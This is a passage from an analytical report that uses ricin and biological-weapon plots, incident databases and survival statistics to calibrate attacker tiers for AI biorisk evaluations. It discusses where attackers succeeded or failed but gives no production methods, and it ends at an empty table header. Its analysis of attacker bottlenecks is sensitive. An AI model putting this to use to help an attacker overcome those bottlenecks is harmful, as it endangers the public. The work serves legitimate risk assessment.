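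Sief Allah H. had no known scientific training, but he had help. Investigators thought he was following a video that a jihadist group had put online in 2016. Prosecutors said one Telegram contact advised him on ricin and another on building a bomb. His wife, Yasmin H., let him use her online payment account. Like Aum's biologists, he had no good way of checking what he had made. The couple bought a hamster to test the ricin on, and the hamster survived. Investigators attributed this to a flawed test, and a security official still considered the ricin potentially lethal.

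Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Court Hands Tunisian 10-Year Sentence for Ricin Bomb Plot* reports that a Düsseldorf court sentenced the Tunisian man to ten years in prison. The court convicted his wife later in 2020. The verdicts settle the main accusations, but much of the detail about his advisers comes from prosecutors' early statements and unnamed officials.

It is less clear how close he was to an attack. Police found ricin and bomb components but no finished bomb, and a German security official considered it very difficult to turn ricin into part of a bomb. By the definitions set out earlier, he reached acquisition but not use, and his plot failed because he did not keep it secret. The case is also censored, because he was arrested before he tried to deliver the ricin.

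The case is more useful for judging the material stage. An untrained man made a small amount of poison in a few weeks with a video and a human adviser, years before chatbots could have helped him. The novice baseline for this stage should therefore include help from videos and human advisers.

### The accusations in Gujarat

In November 2025, police in Gujarat stopped a car at a toll plaza and arrested its driver, Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed, a doctor from Hyderabad with a Chinese medical degree. They said he was carrying illegal weapons and castor oil. Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), an assessment written soon after the arrests, gives his age as 35 and calls the case India's first foiled ricin plot. Police also arrested two younger men, Azad Suleman Sheikh and Mohammad Suhail. According to The Pioneer's *Gujarat ATS unravels Ricin poison terror plot* (2025),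 a police officer said the three had scouted sites in Lucknow, Delhi and Ahmedabad, and that Saiyed's handler had links to Islamic State's Afghan branch.

India's National Investigation Agency took over the case in January 2026. In May it charged all three men with conspiring to carry out mass poisoning in public places, as News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) reports. The charges fall under India's anti-terrorism law, its criminal code and its Arms Act, according to Deccan Chronicle's *NIA charges three in ISIS bioterror plot*. Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026) adds that the doctor allegedly turned his home into a secret laboratory and that his handler promised to make him Islamic State's leader in South Asia. The other two allegedly collected parcels of money and weapons from a hiding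 place in Rajasthan and left them for him elsewhere.

No court had ruled on these claims when the agency filed its charges. Castor oil is an ordinary commercial product, so finding it in a car is weak evidence of ricin. If the allegations are true, the case counts as an attempt but not yet as an acquisition.

It may not be a lone-actor case either. The definition used here excludes people directed by an organisation, and these three allegedly had foreign handlers who guided them and sent them money and weapons. Sief Allah H. also took advice from abroad, though prosecutors described a looser relationship. *Domestic Terrorism Offender Level Database Life Histories* (2025), a study of violent extremists in the United States by the research organisation CNA, scored offenders on how closely they were tied to groups and concluded that being alone is a matter of degree. An evaluator therefore has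 to decide how much outside advice a "lone" attacker gets.

### Three plots with other endings

In January 2018, a London jury convicted the Derby plotters, Munir Mohammed and Rowaida El-Hassan, of preparing terrorist acts. Mohammed worked in a food factory, and El-Hassan had trained as a pharmacist. According to *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), a summary of incident databases kept at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, the couple first planned a ricin attack and then turned to a home-made bomb. El-Hassan's training was more relevant than that of most plotters, so they may not have switched for lack of knowledge. They may have thought a bomb was more likely to work.

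In the London case, nobody produced the poison. In January 2003, police raided a flat in Wood Green, north London, after a former associate of the suspects talked to investigators in Algeria. They found castor beans, equipment and instructions. An early test suggested ricin, but later tests found none. The main suspect, Kamel Bourgass, stabbed a police officer to death during his arrest in Manchester. He received a life sentence for the murder and 17 years for conspiring to cause a public nuisance with poisons or explosives. Juries acquitted some of the other defendants, and prosecutors dropped the cases against the rest.

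A record of this case based on the first headlines would have listed a cell that possessed ricin. Carus (2015) warns in *The History of Biological Weapons Use* that some supposed uses of biological weapons never happened or rest on poor evidence. Collections of cases can therefore make small cells look more capable than they were, while also missing other plots.

Only the Dallas attacker made anybody ill, and she already worked as a hospital laboratory technician. In October 1996 Diane Thompson, one of the cases in Carus's earlier study, infected 12 colleagues with *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes dysentery. All recovered, and a court later sentenced her to 20 years in prison. Her motive does not seem to have been political.

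Thompson got her bacteria from her employer's stock, and the Rajneeshees got theirs from their own clinic. She had neither a doctorate nor a secure state laboratory, but she got further than the Gujarat doctor is accused of getting, because a routine hospital job was more useful for this kind of attack than a medical degree.

### What Ackerman and Pinson found

*An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) compares lone actors and small independent cells with formal terrorist organisations, using one set of records on CBRN incidents involving non-state actors and another on people and groups connected with radiological and nuclear plots. Lone actors' plots were cruder, smaller and less frequent. Their motives were more often personal or narrow, and less often the religious or nationalist causes that drive larger groups. Ackerman and Pinson still considered lone actors a real threat, mainly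 because even a crude attack can cause widespread disruption.

START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* summarises figures from a talk by Pinson. Lone actors and small cells accounted for 14 percent of 458 incidents between 1990 and 2011. About 51 percent of their plots ended in an attack, compared with 42 percent for organisations. Only lone actors and small cells carried out radiological attacks. Pinson nevertheless said that they "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares".

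The gap between 51 and 42 percent is weak evidence that lone actors are better at carrying out their plans. Fourteen percent of 458 is only about 64 incidents, so a difference of nine percentage points could easily be due to chance. Lone plots may also be more likely to enter the records if they end in an attack, because a person who gives up alone may leave no trace, while an organisation that drops a plot leaves members who can talk and documents that soldiers or police may find.

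Lone actors largely matched their ambitions to their abilities. If they choose modest plans because they know their limits, a tool that makes them more capable could also lead them to attempt something worse. Tests that give every participant the same goal cannot detect this effect. Gupta and colleagues, for example, told their participants to aim for at least 100 casualties, which few of the people in these records may ever have considered.

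### How the plotters came to light

A British intelligence agency noticed Sief Allah H.'s online purchases and warned its German counterpart. A member of the public had also reported him as a likely Islamic State sympathiser. The police already knew of him because he had reported his passport missing in December 2017 and his wife had accused him of domestic violence in January 2018, a complaint she later withdrew. After the British warning, German agencies tapped his phone and watched him around the clock.

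Purchases exposed the Cologne plot, and an informant exposed the London one. Insiders also exposed the Rajneeshees, a larger group, but a small plot may collapse after a single tip because nobody else is left to carry it on.

But talking about an attack does not always lead to an arrest. The FBI studied 52 attacks by lone offenders in the United States since 1972, using weapons of any kind. According to WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019), 96 percent of the offenders had produced writing or videos for others to see, and in a quarter of the cases at least one other person became aware of the offender's research. All 52 carried out their attacks, so leaving clues is common among people who succeed as well as among those whom police stop.

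### Lone actors in general, or only the ones who were caught

The ricin plots suggest that lone actors use crude materials, spend little and give themselves away. But police can only report on the people they find. One way to check for this bias is to look at people who were discovered because their attacks worked.

Binder's records of individual attackers, which begin in 1932, include 12 people who each killed at least five others and who killed 203 in total. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives. Only one is known to have had an advanced education, and Binder judges that the rest probably did not. Binder gives no names, but the exception may be Bruce Ivins, who allegedly killed five people. Lack of training is therefore also common among attackers who succeeded in killing, so it cannot be explained only by police catching the least competent plotters.

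Despite their lack of training, these people killed an average of about 17 people each, more than the Tokyo sarin attack did. A search limited to terrorism would miss them. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) notes that the main database of chemical terrorism incidents leaves out purely criminal uses of chemicals, which are thought to be even more common. Binder adds that criminals often attack the public to hurt an employer or a business rival, and that some cause many casualties through ignorance or indifference.

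The ricin plots also do not represent people with inside access. Binder found that attempts to obtain or use sophisticated biological agents were extremely rare and confined to criminals with such access. Insiders have also taken part in chemical attacks. Between 2015 and 2017, a criminal group in Hawaii that included a fumigation company released chloropicrin, an irritant gas, in nightclubs five times. The group was larger than a lone actor, but the case shows that people with a lawful reason to handle a dangerous substance can use it repeatedly before anybody stops them.

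Some plotters may also drop out of the records by changing weapons, as the Derby couple might have done if police had caught them later. Binder counts 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, and in 12 of these they went on to plan a conventional attack. He thinks many successful bombers and gunmen may have considered CBRN weapons first, although nobody has shown this. If he is right, more lone actors try such weapons and give up than the records show, and the success rate among all who try is lower.

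The records have other gaps that could hide more capable people. Binder includes only identified attackers, so any skilled poisoner who was never identified is missing. More than a third of the people with a known location operated in the United States, which he attributes mostly to the openness of American courts. Education is unknown for 393 of the 541 people in the database, who include members of groups as well as individuals. Of the other 148, 54 had some postgraduate education, and the most common professional background was medical. These figures could overstate how qualified the attackers were, because journalists may be more likely to mention a plotter's education if he is a doctor.

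It is therefore reasonable to assume that most lone actors, including those who kill, use crude methods and have limited training. There is much less support for assuming that their purchases or conversations will give them away. Thompson did not need to buy her bacteria, and the authorities also accused her of infecting a boyfriend about a year before she attacked her colleagues. If she did, the first attack was mistaken for an ordinary illness.

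Gaps in the records matter less for attacks that kill thousands, which would be much harder to overlook. Each of Binder's 12 killers caused at least five of the 203 deaths, so none can have killed more than 148 people, far below the 10,000 deaths at which Righetti starts counting.

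## Turning incident records into rates and durations

The cases above are too few to show how often attackers succeed or how long they usually keep trying. Evaluators who want such figures turn to incident databases, which record hundreds of attempts but only a few facts about each. The totals differ enormously between databases, mainly because the compilers count different things.

### What each database counts

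The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) covers terrorism with all kinds of weapons, and only 38 of its more than 200,000 incidents between 1970 and 2019 were biological. A specialised database, Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), listed 107 bioterrorist incidents as of its 2017 update. The newer Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database covers 1990 to 2024. Binder gives its total as 593 events, of which 22.3 percent, or about 132, involved a biological agent.

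All three come from START, so they are not independent counts. *Breaking taboos*, a study of insurgents and CBRN weapons, notes that the GTD omits plots that never led to an attack, which is why its figure is low. The specialised data include such plots, with a low bar for inclusion. START's plot category ranges from a group discussing whether to seek an agent to a failed attempt to get one, according to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence and security. Some of these events count only as interest under the definitions set out earlier. The counts of actual or attempted biological attacks are much closer, with 28 since 1990 in Binder and 38 since 1970 in the GTD.

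START also separates events by motive, keeping purely criminal cases in a separate prototype database. It holds 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, and individuals were responsible for 87 percent of them. About 68 percent of the criminal events were attacks or attempted attacks, compared with 48 percent in the main database. Leaving these events out probably makes lone actors look less capable than they are. But 62 percent of the criminal events took place in the United States, where court records are easy to find, and those records may over-represent completed crimes.

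Older collections also differ. *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999) used one with 415 cases from 1960 to January 1999. START says on its *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Data Portal* that it built its own databases because the compilers of most existing ones treated all sources as equally reliable and made little effort to check that events had happened.

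Totals also change between editions. Righetti worked with 581 events, 12 fewer than Binder. START's researchers add new events to each edition and search for older ones that have only recently come to light. They also compare the GTD with other sources to find missing incidents. A rate is therefore hard to check unless its author names the edition.

The number of events is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. In 1998 the Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group, all but two of the events that Chinese authorities reported between 1990 and 2024. If nine groups each try once and fail, while a tenth carries out 20 successful attacks, the success rate is 69 percent per event but only 10 percent per group. An evaluator who wants to know whether a typical group in a tier would succeed needs the rate per group, which the published totals don't provide.

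### From counts to acquisition rates

Righetti treats the 581 events as attempts by terrorists to obtain a CBRN weapon and counts 263 as successful. He then narrows the figures to individuals, to biological agents, and to individuals who sought biological agents. For comparison, he cites Carus, who found 14 twentieth-century cases of terrorists interested in a biological weapon, including eight in which they acquired one. The table adds a 95 percent interval to each rate.

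| Attempts | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 263 of 581 | 45% | 41% to 49% |
| By individuals | 21 of 82 | 26% | 17% to 36% |
| With biological agents | 26 of 130 | 20% | 14% to 28% |
| By individuals, with biological agents | 10 of 48 | 21% | 12% to 34% |
| Terrorists in Carus's study, with biological agents | 8 of 14 | 57% | 33% to 79% |

These are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples better than the usual textbook formula. (For one success in 13 attempts, the textbook formula gives a lower limit below zero.) If p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96, the two limits are

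(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 10 successes in 48 attempts, the formula gives (0.248 ± 0.122)/1.080, or 12 to 34 percent, so the record is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about one in eight to one in three. This range is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that the database is a fair sample of them.

Righetti's categories overlap, since the 48 attempts by individuals with biological agents count among both the 82 attempts by individuals and the 130 attempts with biological agents. Separating them suggests that working alone was a handicap with other CBRN weapons but made no visible difference with biological ones. With biological agents, individuals succeeded in 21 percent of attempts and everyone else in 20 percent (16 of 82). With other CBRN weapons, individuals succeeded in 32 percent (11 of 34) and everyone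 else in 54 percent (226 of 417). One possible reason is that individuals chose easier biological agents. About half of all the biological events involved toxins, and a plotter who wants ricin has a much simpler task than one who wants a dangerous strain of anthrax.

However, these figures probably do not measure acquisition. Binder counts attacks or attempted attacks in 284 of his 593 events (48 percent) and in 28 of the biological events (21 percent). Righetti's proportions of successes are nearly the same. If his successes were acquisitions, they should outnumber attacks, because they would include people who obtained a weapon and never used it. Binder's breakdown by ideology also uses the heading "success" for the share of events that were attacks. Righetti therefore probably counted attacks and attempted attacks, although neither work confirms it.

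Counting attacks is an unreliable way to measure acquisition. The Cologne plotter counts as a failure although he had produced ricin, and cases like his make acquisition look rarer than it was. Aum's sprayings of harmless bacteria count as successes, which makes acquisition look more common than it was. Telling which error is larger requires going through the events one by one.

Pinson found that lone actors and small cells carried out their plots somewhat more often than organisations did, but in Righetti's figures individuals carried out theirs much less often than everyone else, at 26 percent against 48 percent. Pinson's older data combined individuals with small cells, which the newer database treats separately. Cells account for 7.8 percent of Binder's events, and the type of attacker is unknown in another 13.7 percent. Whether lone actors seem better or worse than organisations at carrying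 out their plans may depend on how a compiler classifies small cells, such as a married couple.

Carus's cases include groups, so his 57 percent is best compared with the 20 percent for all attempts with biological agents. The intervals for the two rates don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The two lists probably have different rules for what counts as an attempt. Reclassifying one case in such a short list also moves the rate by seven percentage points.

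Righetti treats 57 percent as too high for his purposes. He warns that databases tend to include successes more often than failed attempts, which would make the other rates too high as well. But he also suggests that some of the plotters wanted closely monitored substances such as sarin, and that ordinary biological equipment may be easier to get. He settles on about 20 percent from the START data. That is a reasonable summary of the record, but it covers a mix of plots that often involved toxins, so it shouldn't be used as the chance of obtaining a particular pathogen.

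### How long attackers keep trying

A success rate per attempt is of limited use if attackers can try again. Righetti illustrates this with ten imaginary plotters. All would work for one month, but only two would continue for three. One month allows one try with a 10 percent chance of success, and three months allow three tries with a 50 percent chance of at least one success. Three independent tries at 10 percent would give only 27 percent, so the example seems to assume that people learn from failure. The expected number of successful plotters is 1.8, but it would rise to five if an AI system let everybody make three tries in one month. Such a speed-up matters more when more people would otherwise give up early.

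To find out how many give up early, Righetti uses Rose Hadshar's estimates, based on published accounts, of how long 13 CBRN plots since the Second World War lasted. Her sources included Carus, so her cases and his are not independent. At least six of the 13 plots (46 percent) lasted three months, five (38 percent) lasted six months, three (23 percent) lasted a year and one (8 percent) lasted two years.

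Such estimates require a good deal of judgement, starting with when a plot began. The Rajneeshee plot, for example, looks several months longer if counted from the clinic's purchase of the bacteria than from Puja's first known interest in salmonella. Calendar time can also differ greatly from effort. Righetti cites a study of terrorists in general by Smith and colleagues, in which lone actors were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparatory act. More than half of the plots Hadshar examined lasted less than three months. The two counts probably start from different points, since lone terrorists are unlikely to be twenty times as patient as people who want CBRN weapons. Righetti also notes that it is unclear how much Smith's subjects did during those years.

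Righetti derives a simple curve from Hadshar's plots, expert forecasts and several comparisons. Of the people who put in at least one month, the share still trying after t months is t to the power −1, or 1/t, so half remain after two months and a quarter after four. He is unsure how steep the curve should be, so he gives the exponent a 90 percent range from −1.55 to −0.5. With an exponent of −1.55, each doubling of time leaves about 35 percent of the people who were still trying, compared with about 70 percent at −0.5.

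| Months | Hadshar's 13 plots | Curve with exponent −1 | Curve with exponents from −1.55 to −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 33% | 18% to 58% |
| 6 | 38% | 17% | 6% to 41% |
| 12 | 23% | 8% | 2% to 29% |
| 24 | 8% | 4% | 1% to 20% |

The share of plots still going is above the central curve at every point, and more than twice as high as the curve at six and twelve months. Matching the plots exactly would take exponents between about −0.5 and −0.8, which are within Righetti's range but towards the end where attackers persist longest. Thirteen plots are too few to determine the curve precisely. The Wilson interval for six of 13 at three months runs from 23 to 71 percent, which includes the central curve, but the curve falls just below the interval at six months.

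The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Under a 1/t curve, people become less likely to quit the longer they have been trying, as would happen if many dabblers dropped out early and left a committed few. Righetti reports that curves of this family fit all his comparison data well. But each series has at most four points, and the share still trying can only fall, so many curves would fit. For example, if 46 percent are still trying at three months, as Hadshar found, and 8 percent of those remaining quit each month, the shares at the later dates are 36, 22 and 8 percent, almost exactly what she found. The two curves diverge after that. Of the people still trying at two years, half would still be trying at four years under Righetti's curve, but only about 14 percent would be under the steady loss. He stops at two years because by then a science graduate could be well on the way to a doctorate.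 Evaluators who want to model a group as stubborn as Aum should not simply extend his curve.

### Where the main text and the appendix differ

Righetti gives two sets of figures for how long plots persist, and they don't quite agree. The main text replaces Hadshar's single percentages with ranges for case studies: 46 to 58 percent of plots were still going at three months, 37 to 64 percent at six, 5 to 45 percent at twelve and 5 to 25 percent at twenty-four. The upper figure rises between three and six months. Those two figures presumably come from different sets of plots, because a plot that has ended by month three cannot still be running at month six. The appendix covers a second set of cases, 14 lone-actor plots that mostly involved explosives. Of these, 67 percent were still going at three months and 33 percent at six, both outside the main text's ranges.

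The main text and the appendix also give different forecasts, although both cite the same survey. In the main text, the typical forecast is that about 35 percent of lone attackers would spend three months on a biological weapon, 15 percent six months and 5 percent a year. In the appendix, the typical forecast is 50 percent for three months, 20 or 25 percent for six months (depending on the group of forecasters) and 8 percent for a year.

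Two sentences also misdescribe the curve. The main text gives someone who has put in a month and a half about a 32 percent chance of reaching three months. Under the halving rule, the chance should be 50 percent; 32 percent is roughly right for someone who has put in one month. The appendix says that a share of 0.35 to 0.7 of people "drop out" at each doubling, but in the worked figures beside it, this is the share who stay. Neither error changes the central curve, which is nearly identical in both places. For anyone reusing the numbers, the formula is more reliable than the sentences around it.

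### Arrests as censored cases

Many of the plots Hadshar covers ended because police arrested the plotters. Righetti acknowledges that her percentages probably understate how long these people would have continued. For example, the Cologne plotter's four weeks of work are only the minimum he was willing to put in. An invented dataset of eight plots shows how much such censored cases can matter.

| Plot | Months it lasted | How it ended |
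|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Gave up |
| B | 3 | Arrest |
| C | 4 | Arrest |
| D | 5 | Gave up |
| E | 7 | Arrest |
| F | 9 | Gave up |
| G | 15 | Arrest |
| H | 20 | Gave up |

The simplest approach counts every ending, including arrest, as a decision to quit. Four of the eight plots were still active after six months and two after twelve, so the estimated persistence rates are 50 and 25 percent. Leaving out the arrested plotters does not improve the estimates. Of the four who gave up, two lasted more than six months and one more than twelve, which gives the same rates from half as much data.

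The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each plot for as long as it ran and lowers the estimate only when somebody gives up. Eight plots are running when A gives up, so the share not abandoned falls to 7/8. Police then arrest B and C, which removes them from the count but doesn't lower the share. Five plots are running when D gives up, so the share falls to 7/8 × 4/5, or 70 percent. After E's arrest, three are running when F gives up, so the share falls by a third, to 47 percent. The estimate is 70 percent at six months instead of 50, and 47 percent at twelve months instead of 25.

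The method assumes that the arrested plotters would have carried on for as long as the others who were still active at the time. The adjusted figures are too high if police mostly catch careless dabblers who would soon have lost interest, and too low if the most active plotters attract the most attention. Without this assumption, the invented data give only a range for each share. The shares are 50 and 25 percent if everyone arrested would have quit that day, and 75 and 63 percent if none of them would have quit within the year.

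A plot also ends when the attack is carried out, which doesn't mean the attacker lost patience. A simple table of durations would nevertheless group someone who attacked after four months with people who gave up in the fourth month. Hadshar's published percentages do not separate plotters who quit from those who were arrested or carried out their attacks, so nobody can correct for this from the percentages alone. Seven of her 13 plots ended within three months. The share of plots lasting beyond three months should rise by about eight percentage points for each of those seven that ended with the arrest of someone who would otherwise have continued past that point.

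The uncorrected durations better estimate how much time attackers actually get before something stops them. To estimate how long attackers would be willing to work, evaluators have to make the correction and treat arrests as censored. Righetti's model requires the second estimate because it has a separate factor for people whom the authorities catch, so using the uncorrected durations would count the same arrests twice.

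### Attempts that never enter the record

No statistical method can correct for plots that nobody recorded. US police forces have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle locally, and they may choose not to publicise them. Righetti found about eight public ricin incidents in the US this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some of the experts he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin, which is over thirty times the rate of public incidents.

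Attempts missing from the database make CBRN plots look rarer than they are. They also distort the success rate, usually upwards, because a failed purchase or an abandoned experiment leaves less evidence than an attack. If the database had missed one failure for every recorded attempt by an individual with a biological agent, the true success rate would be 10 in 96, or about 10 percent instead of 21 percent. Binder's breakdown by ideology suggests that such gaps exist. All 22 recorded events by anti-abortion extremists were attacks, compared with two of 22 by right-wing extremists. At least one anti-abortion extremist probably planned such an attack and then abandoned it, but the database records no such case.

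Some undetected attempts succeeded, and omitting them lowers the recorded success rate. The Rajneeshee outbreak nearly passed for ordinary food poisoning, and an attacker who infects one person may never be noticed. For attacks with common germs and few victims, it isn't clear whether hidden successes or hidden failures distort the rate more. Among attempts to obtain a rare or closely guarded agent, hidden failures probably far outnumber hidden successes.

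Policing also affects the recorded success rate. According to Binder, the number of abandoned and foiled plots seems to rise and fall with enforcement. When police look harder, they find more plots early, and the recorded success rate drops. Part of the drop is real, because police have prevented some attacks, and the rest comes from recording hopeless plots that would once have gone unnoticed.

Reporting can distort incident rates. Tucker observed that incidents and hoaxes with toxic or infectious agents increased after Aum's attack on Tokyo. Some of that growth may have come from copycats, but reporters and officials were also paying more attention, so counts from such a period overstate the increase. START's researchers keep finding older events, so each edition undercounts the most recent years. Mistaken early reports, like those of ricin in London, inflate the acquisition rate.

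Publicity also varies by country. The United States, with its open courts, accounts for 21 percent of the events in the database. About 39 percent of the American events were attacks, compared with 50 percent elsewhere. Failed plots may more often stay hidden in other countries, but differences in policing and the many attacks in war zones such as Iraq could also explain the gap.

People who gave up early are the most likely to be missing from the records, so recorded plots make attackers look more persistent than they are. Arrests bias the records in the opposite direction. Righetti mentions both biases and adds that people drawn to biological weapons may be unusually determined to begin with.

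The gap between his curve and Hadshar's plots can be used to estimate how many people would have to be missing from the record for the two to agree. If all 13 of her plots lasted at least a month, and the unrecorded plotters also worked for a month but quit before the date being compared, five such people would have to be missing to lower her 46 percent at three months to the curve's 33 percent. Matching the curve would take 17 missing people at six months, 23 at twelve and 11 at twenty-four. The numbers would be higher still if the arrested plotters would otherwise have kept going. Nobody has counted these missing people, but the numbers are plausible because they amount to fewer than two for every recorded plot.

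## How well the tiers in use fit the cases

Incident databases give evaluators a rough success rate and some idea of how long attackers persist. But a tier also specifies money, staff, skill and facilities, which the databases seldom record. For these, evaluators have to rely on the few cases that courts, investigators and historians have examined closely.

The table below compares the four main cases with one lone actor, the Cologne ricin plotter. Aum has two columns because its chemical and biological programmes shared little except leaders and money. Each cell has a confidence mark. H means physical evidence, records from the time or court findings support the entry. M means the entry rests mainly on participants' memories or on an official account never tested at trial. L means it is an estimate or the sources conflict. Entries about the sender of the letters are marked M at most because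 they all depend on Ivins being guilty.

| | Rajneeshees | Aum, chemical | Aum, biological | Al-Qaeda, anthrax | Letters, if Ivins sent them | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent on the weapon | Small, no figure (L) | About $60 million, mostly on a failed factory (M) | Unknown (L) | $2,000 to $4,000 at first, total unknown (L) | Almost none of his own (M) | Probably hundreds of euros (L) |
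| Staff | About 12, at most 4 in the laboratory (M) | 5 in the laboratory, about 100 at the factory (M) | At least 6 (M) | 1 or 2 scientists (M) | 1 (M) | 1, plus his wife and online advisers (M) |
| Skill | Nurse practitioner, laboratory technician (H) | Master's degree in chemistry (H) | Veterinary training, unfinished research on viruses (H) | Doctorate in microbiology, then a bachelor's degree (H) | Doctorate, 21 years with anthrax (M) | None known (M) |
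| Facilities | Own licensed clinic laboratory (H) | Own laboratory and factory (H) | Improvised plants on own land (M) | New laboratory that may never have worked (L) | Secure Army laboratory (M) | A flat (H) |
| Time | 3 to 11 months to first use (M) | 19 months from laboratory to first sarin deaths (M) | 5 years, with a break (M) | 2.5 years, then interrupted (M) | Days or weeks (L) | 4 weeks, then interrupted (M) |
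| Failure point | Delivery in some attempts, secrecy a year later (M) | Large-scale production, delivery (H) | Material, then production and delivery (M) | Material, then the invasion (M) | None before use (H) | Secrecy (H) |
| Outcome | 751 ill, no deaths (H) | 22 deaths, number of injured disputed (H) | No known illness (H) | No known attack (H) | 5 deaths, 17 other infections (H) | Poison made, not used (H) |

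Every outcome is marked H, but none of the budgets are, because deaths and outbreaks leave medical records while few plotters keep accounts. Plotters who belong to an organisation can also use what it already owns. Each of Righetti's tiers has a budget in dollars, so the budget looks like the most exact entry, although it has the least historical support.

### The cases on Righetti's ladder

Only the Cologne plotter comes close to fitting one of Righetti's tiers, that of non-expert individuals, who have no more than an undergraduate degree and work at home. But he probably spent far less than that tier's minimum budget of $10,000.

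There were too many Rajneeshees for the two tiers of individuals, which cover at most five people, and they had none of the doctorates that the three tiers of groups assume. Counting only the four people in the laboratory would make them non-expert individuals, but that tier assumes a basic set-up at home, and they had a licensed clinic, which is much more than that.

Aum's sarin team also had five people. Its chemist, Tsuchiya, had a master's degree, which is too much for the lowest tier and too little for the second. The sect's budget of $60 million fits both the third and fourth tiers, which overlap between $10 million and $100 million. That budget lies between the $30 million that South Africa spent on biological weapons and the $80 million that Iraq spent, according to estimates Righetti cites. (The Soviet programme, at an estimated $35 billion, is beyond the top tier, which ends at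 $10 billion.) An evaluator who placed Aum by its budget would assume it had a team of people with relevant doctorates, but neither of its lead scientists had one.

Al-Qaeda could fit any of three tiers. Sufaat's bachelor's degree suggests the first, Rauf's doctorate the second, and the organisation's income the third. Righetti cites the finances of both al-Qaeda and Aum in a note to the third tier's budget. Those finances are a reasonable guide to what such groups could afford, but they don't show whom the groups could recruit.

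Righetti's examples of lone attackers include Ivins, the suspected sender of the anthrax letters. Ivins had a doctorate and worked alone, which would put him in the second tier, where attackers may have access to a university facility. But the government says he had a state laboratory and a flask of anthrax that other people had largely produced, and Righetti reserves facilities of that standard for the top tier.

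### The cases on Zhang's scales

Zhang's separate attributes capture such unevenness better. The next table places the cases on five of his scales and omits the sixth, skill with AI models, which none of these attackers needed. Neither Zhang nor Righetti made these placements, and some are debatable. A higher number means a more capable or better-resourced attacker.

| | Knowledge (1 to 5) | Organisation (1 to 5) | Infrastructure (1 to 4) | Money spent (1 to 5) | Money available (1 to 5) | Time (1 to 5) |
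|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees | 3 or 4 | 2 to 4 | 3 | 1 or 2 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Aum, chemical | 4 | 2 in the laboratory, 4 or 5 at the factory | 3 for the laboratory, 4 for the factory | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Aum, biological | 3 | 2 or more | 3 | Unknown | 5 | 5 |
| Al-Qaeda | 3 | 1 for the scientists, 5 for the organisation | 3, if the laboratory worked | 2 or more | 5 | 5 |
| Letters, if Ivins | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Unknown | 2 or 3 |
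| Cologne | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 or more |

Money has two columns because Zhang defines financial capacity as the capital an attacker has available, but set the boundaries between levels using what past attackers spent. Aum's chemists are at level 5 on both measures. Al-Qaeda's anthrax project is at level 2 by its documented budget and level 5 by the organisation's income, a difference of almost the whole scale.

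Zhang's infrastructure scale puts people who can use somebody else's restricted facility at level 2 and people who own one at level 3, which ranks the Rajneeshees' clinic above Ivins's Army laboratory. For the few weeks that Ivins allegedly needed, the contents of the laboratory mattered far more than who owned it. Ownership does matter to an attacker who needs years, because an employer can withdraw access at any time.

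Each of Zhang's levels of organisation adds a feature: first a leader, then specialised roles, central command and a memory that outlasts individual members. Each level also has a rough headcount, and a group can match one level by its features and another by its headcount. The Rajneeshees took orders from Sheela, which suggests the central command of level 4, but a level 4 organisation has at least thirty people. By headcount, their dozen plotters are on the boundary between levels 2 and 3, and the four in the laboratory are on the boundary between levels 1 and 2. The levels therefore overlap in this case, although Zhang says that levels within an attribute don't.

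His knowledge scale has a clear advantage over a list of degrees. Level 3 describes someone who can plan an approach, and level 4 someone who can carry out the work and solve problems alone. Rauf had a doctorate but, as far as anyone knows, only planned, so he is at level 3. Tsuchiya had a master's degree and is at level 4. But the evidence for Tsuchiya's level is largely that he made sarin. If evaluators rate attackers by what they achieved, they can't use the same cases to find out how often people at that level succeed. A degree is a cruder measure, but it avoids this problem because it is fixed before the attempt begins.

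### What the companies write

Most large AI developers publish frameworks that list which capabilities would lead them to add safeguards. Zhang found twelve companies with such frameworks and copied out every description of an attacker in the passages on CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Three companies (Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia) described no attacker. His survey ends on 21 April 2026, so its quotations need checking against later versions of the frameworks.

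Anthropic has changed its wording the most. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company added a threshold in March 2025 for AI that could help "moderately resourced state programs". A year later, Zhang found that the policy referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, refers to a "well-resourced team".

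OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the company was still using it to judge a new model on 7 August, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Zhang quotes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025. In a note to its announcement of that version, Google DeepMind (2025) says that version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026 and added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. Zhang quotes version 2.0 of Meta's framework, dated 8 April 2026.

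The table tests these descriptions against the attackers in the cases. It leaves aside how much harm they did.

| Company and version | Description | Cases it covers | Cases it leaves out | Words without a measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
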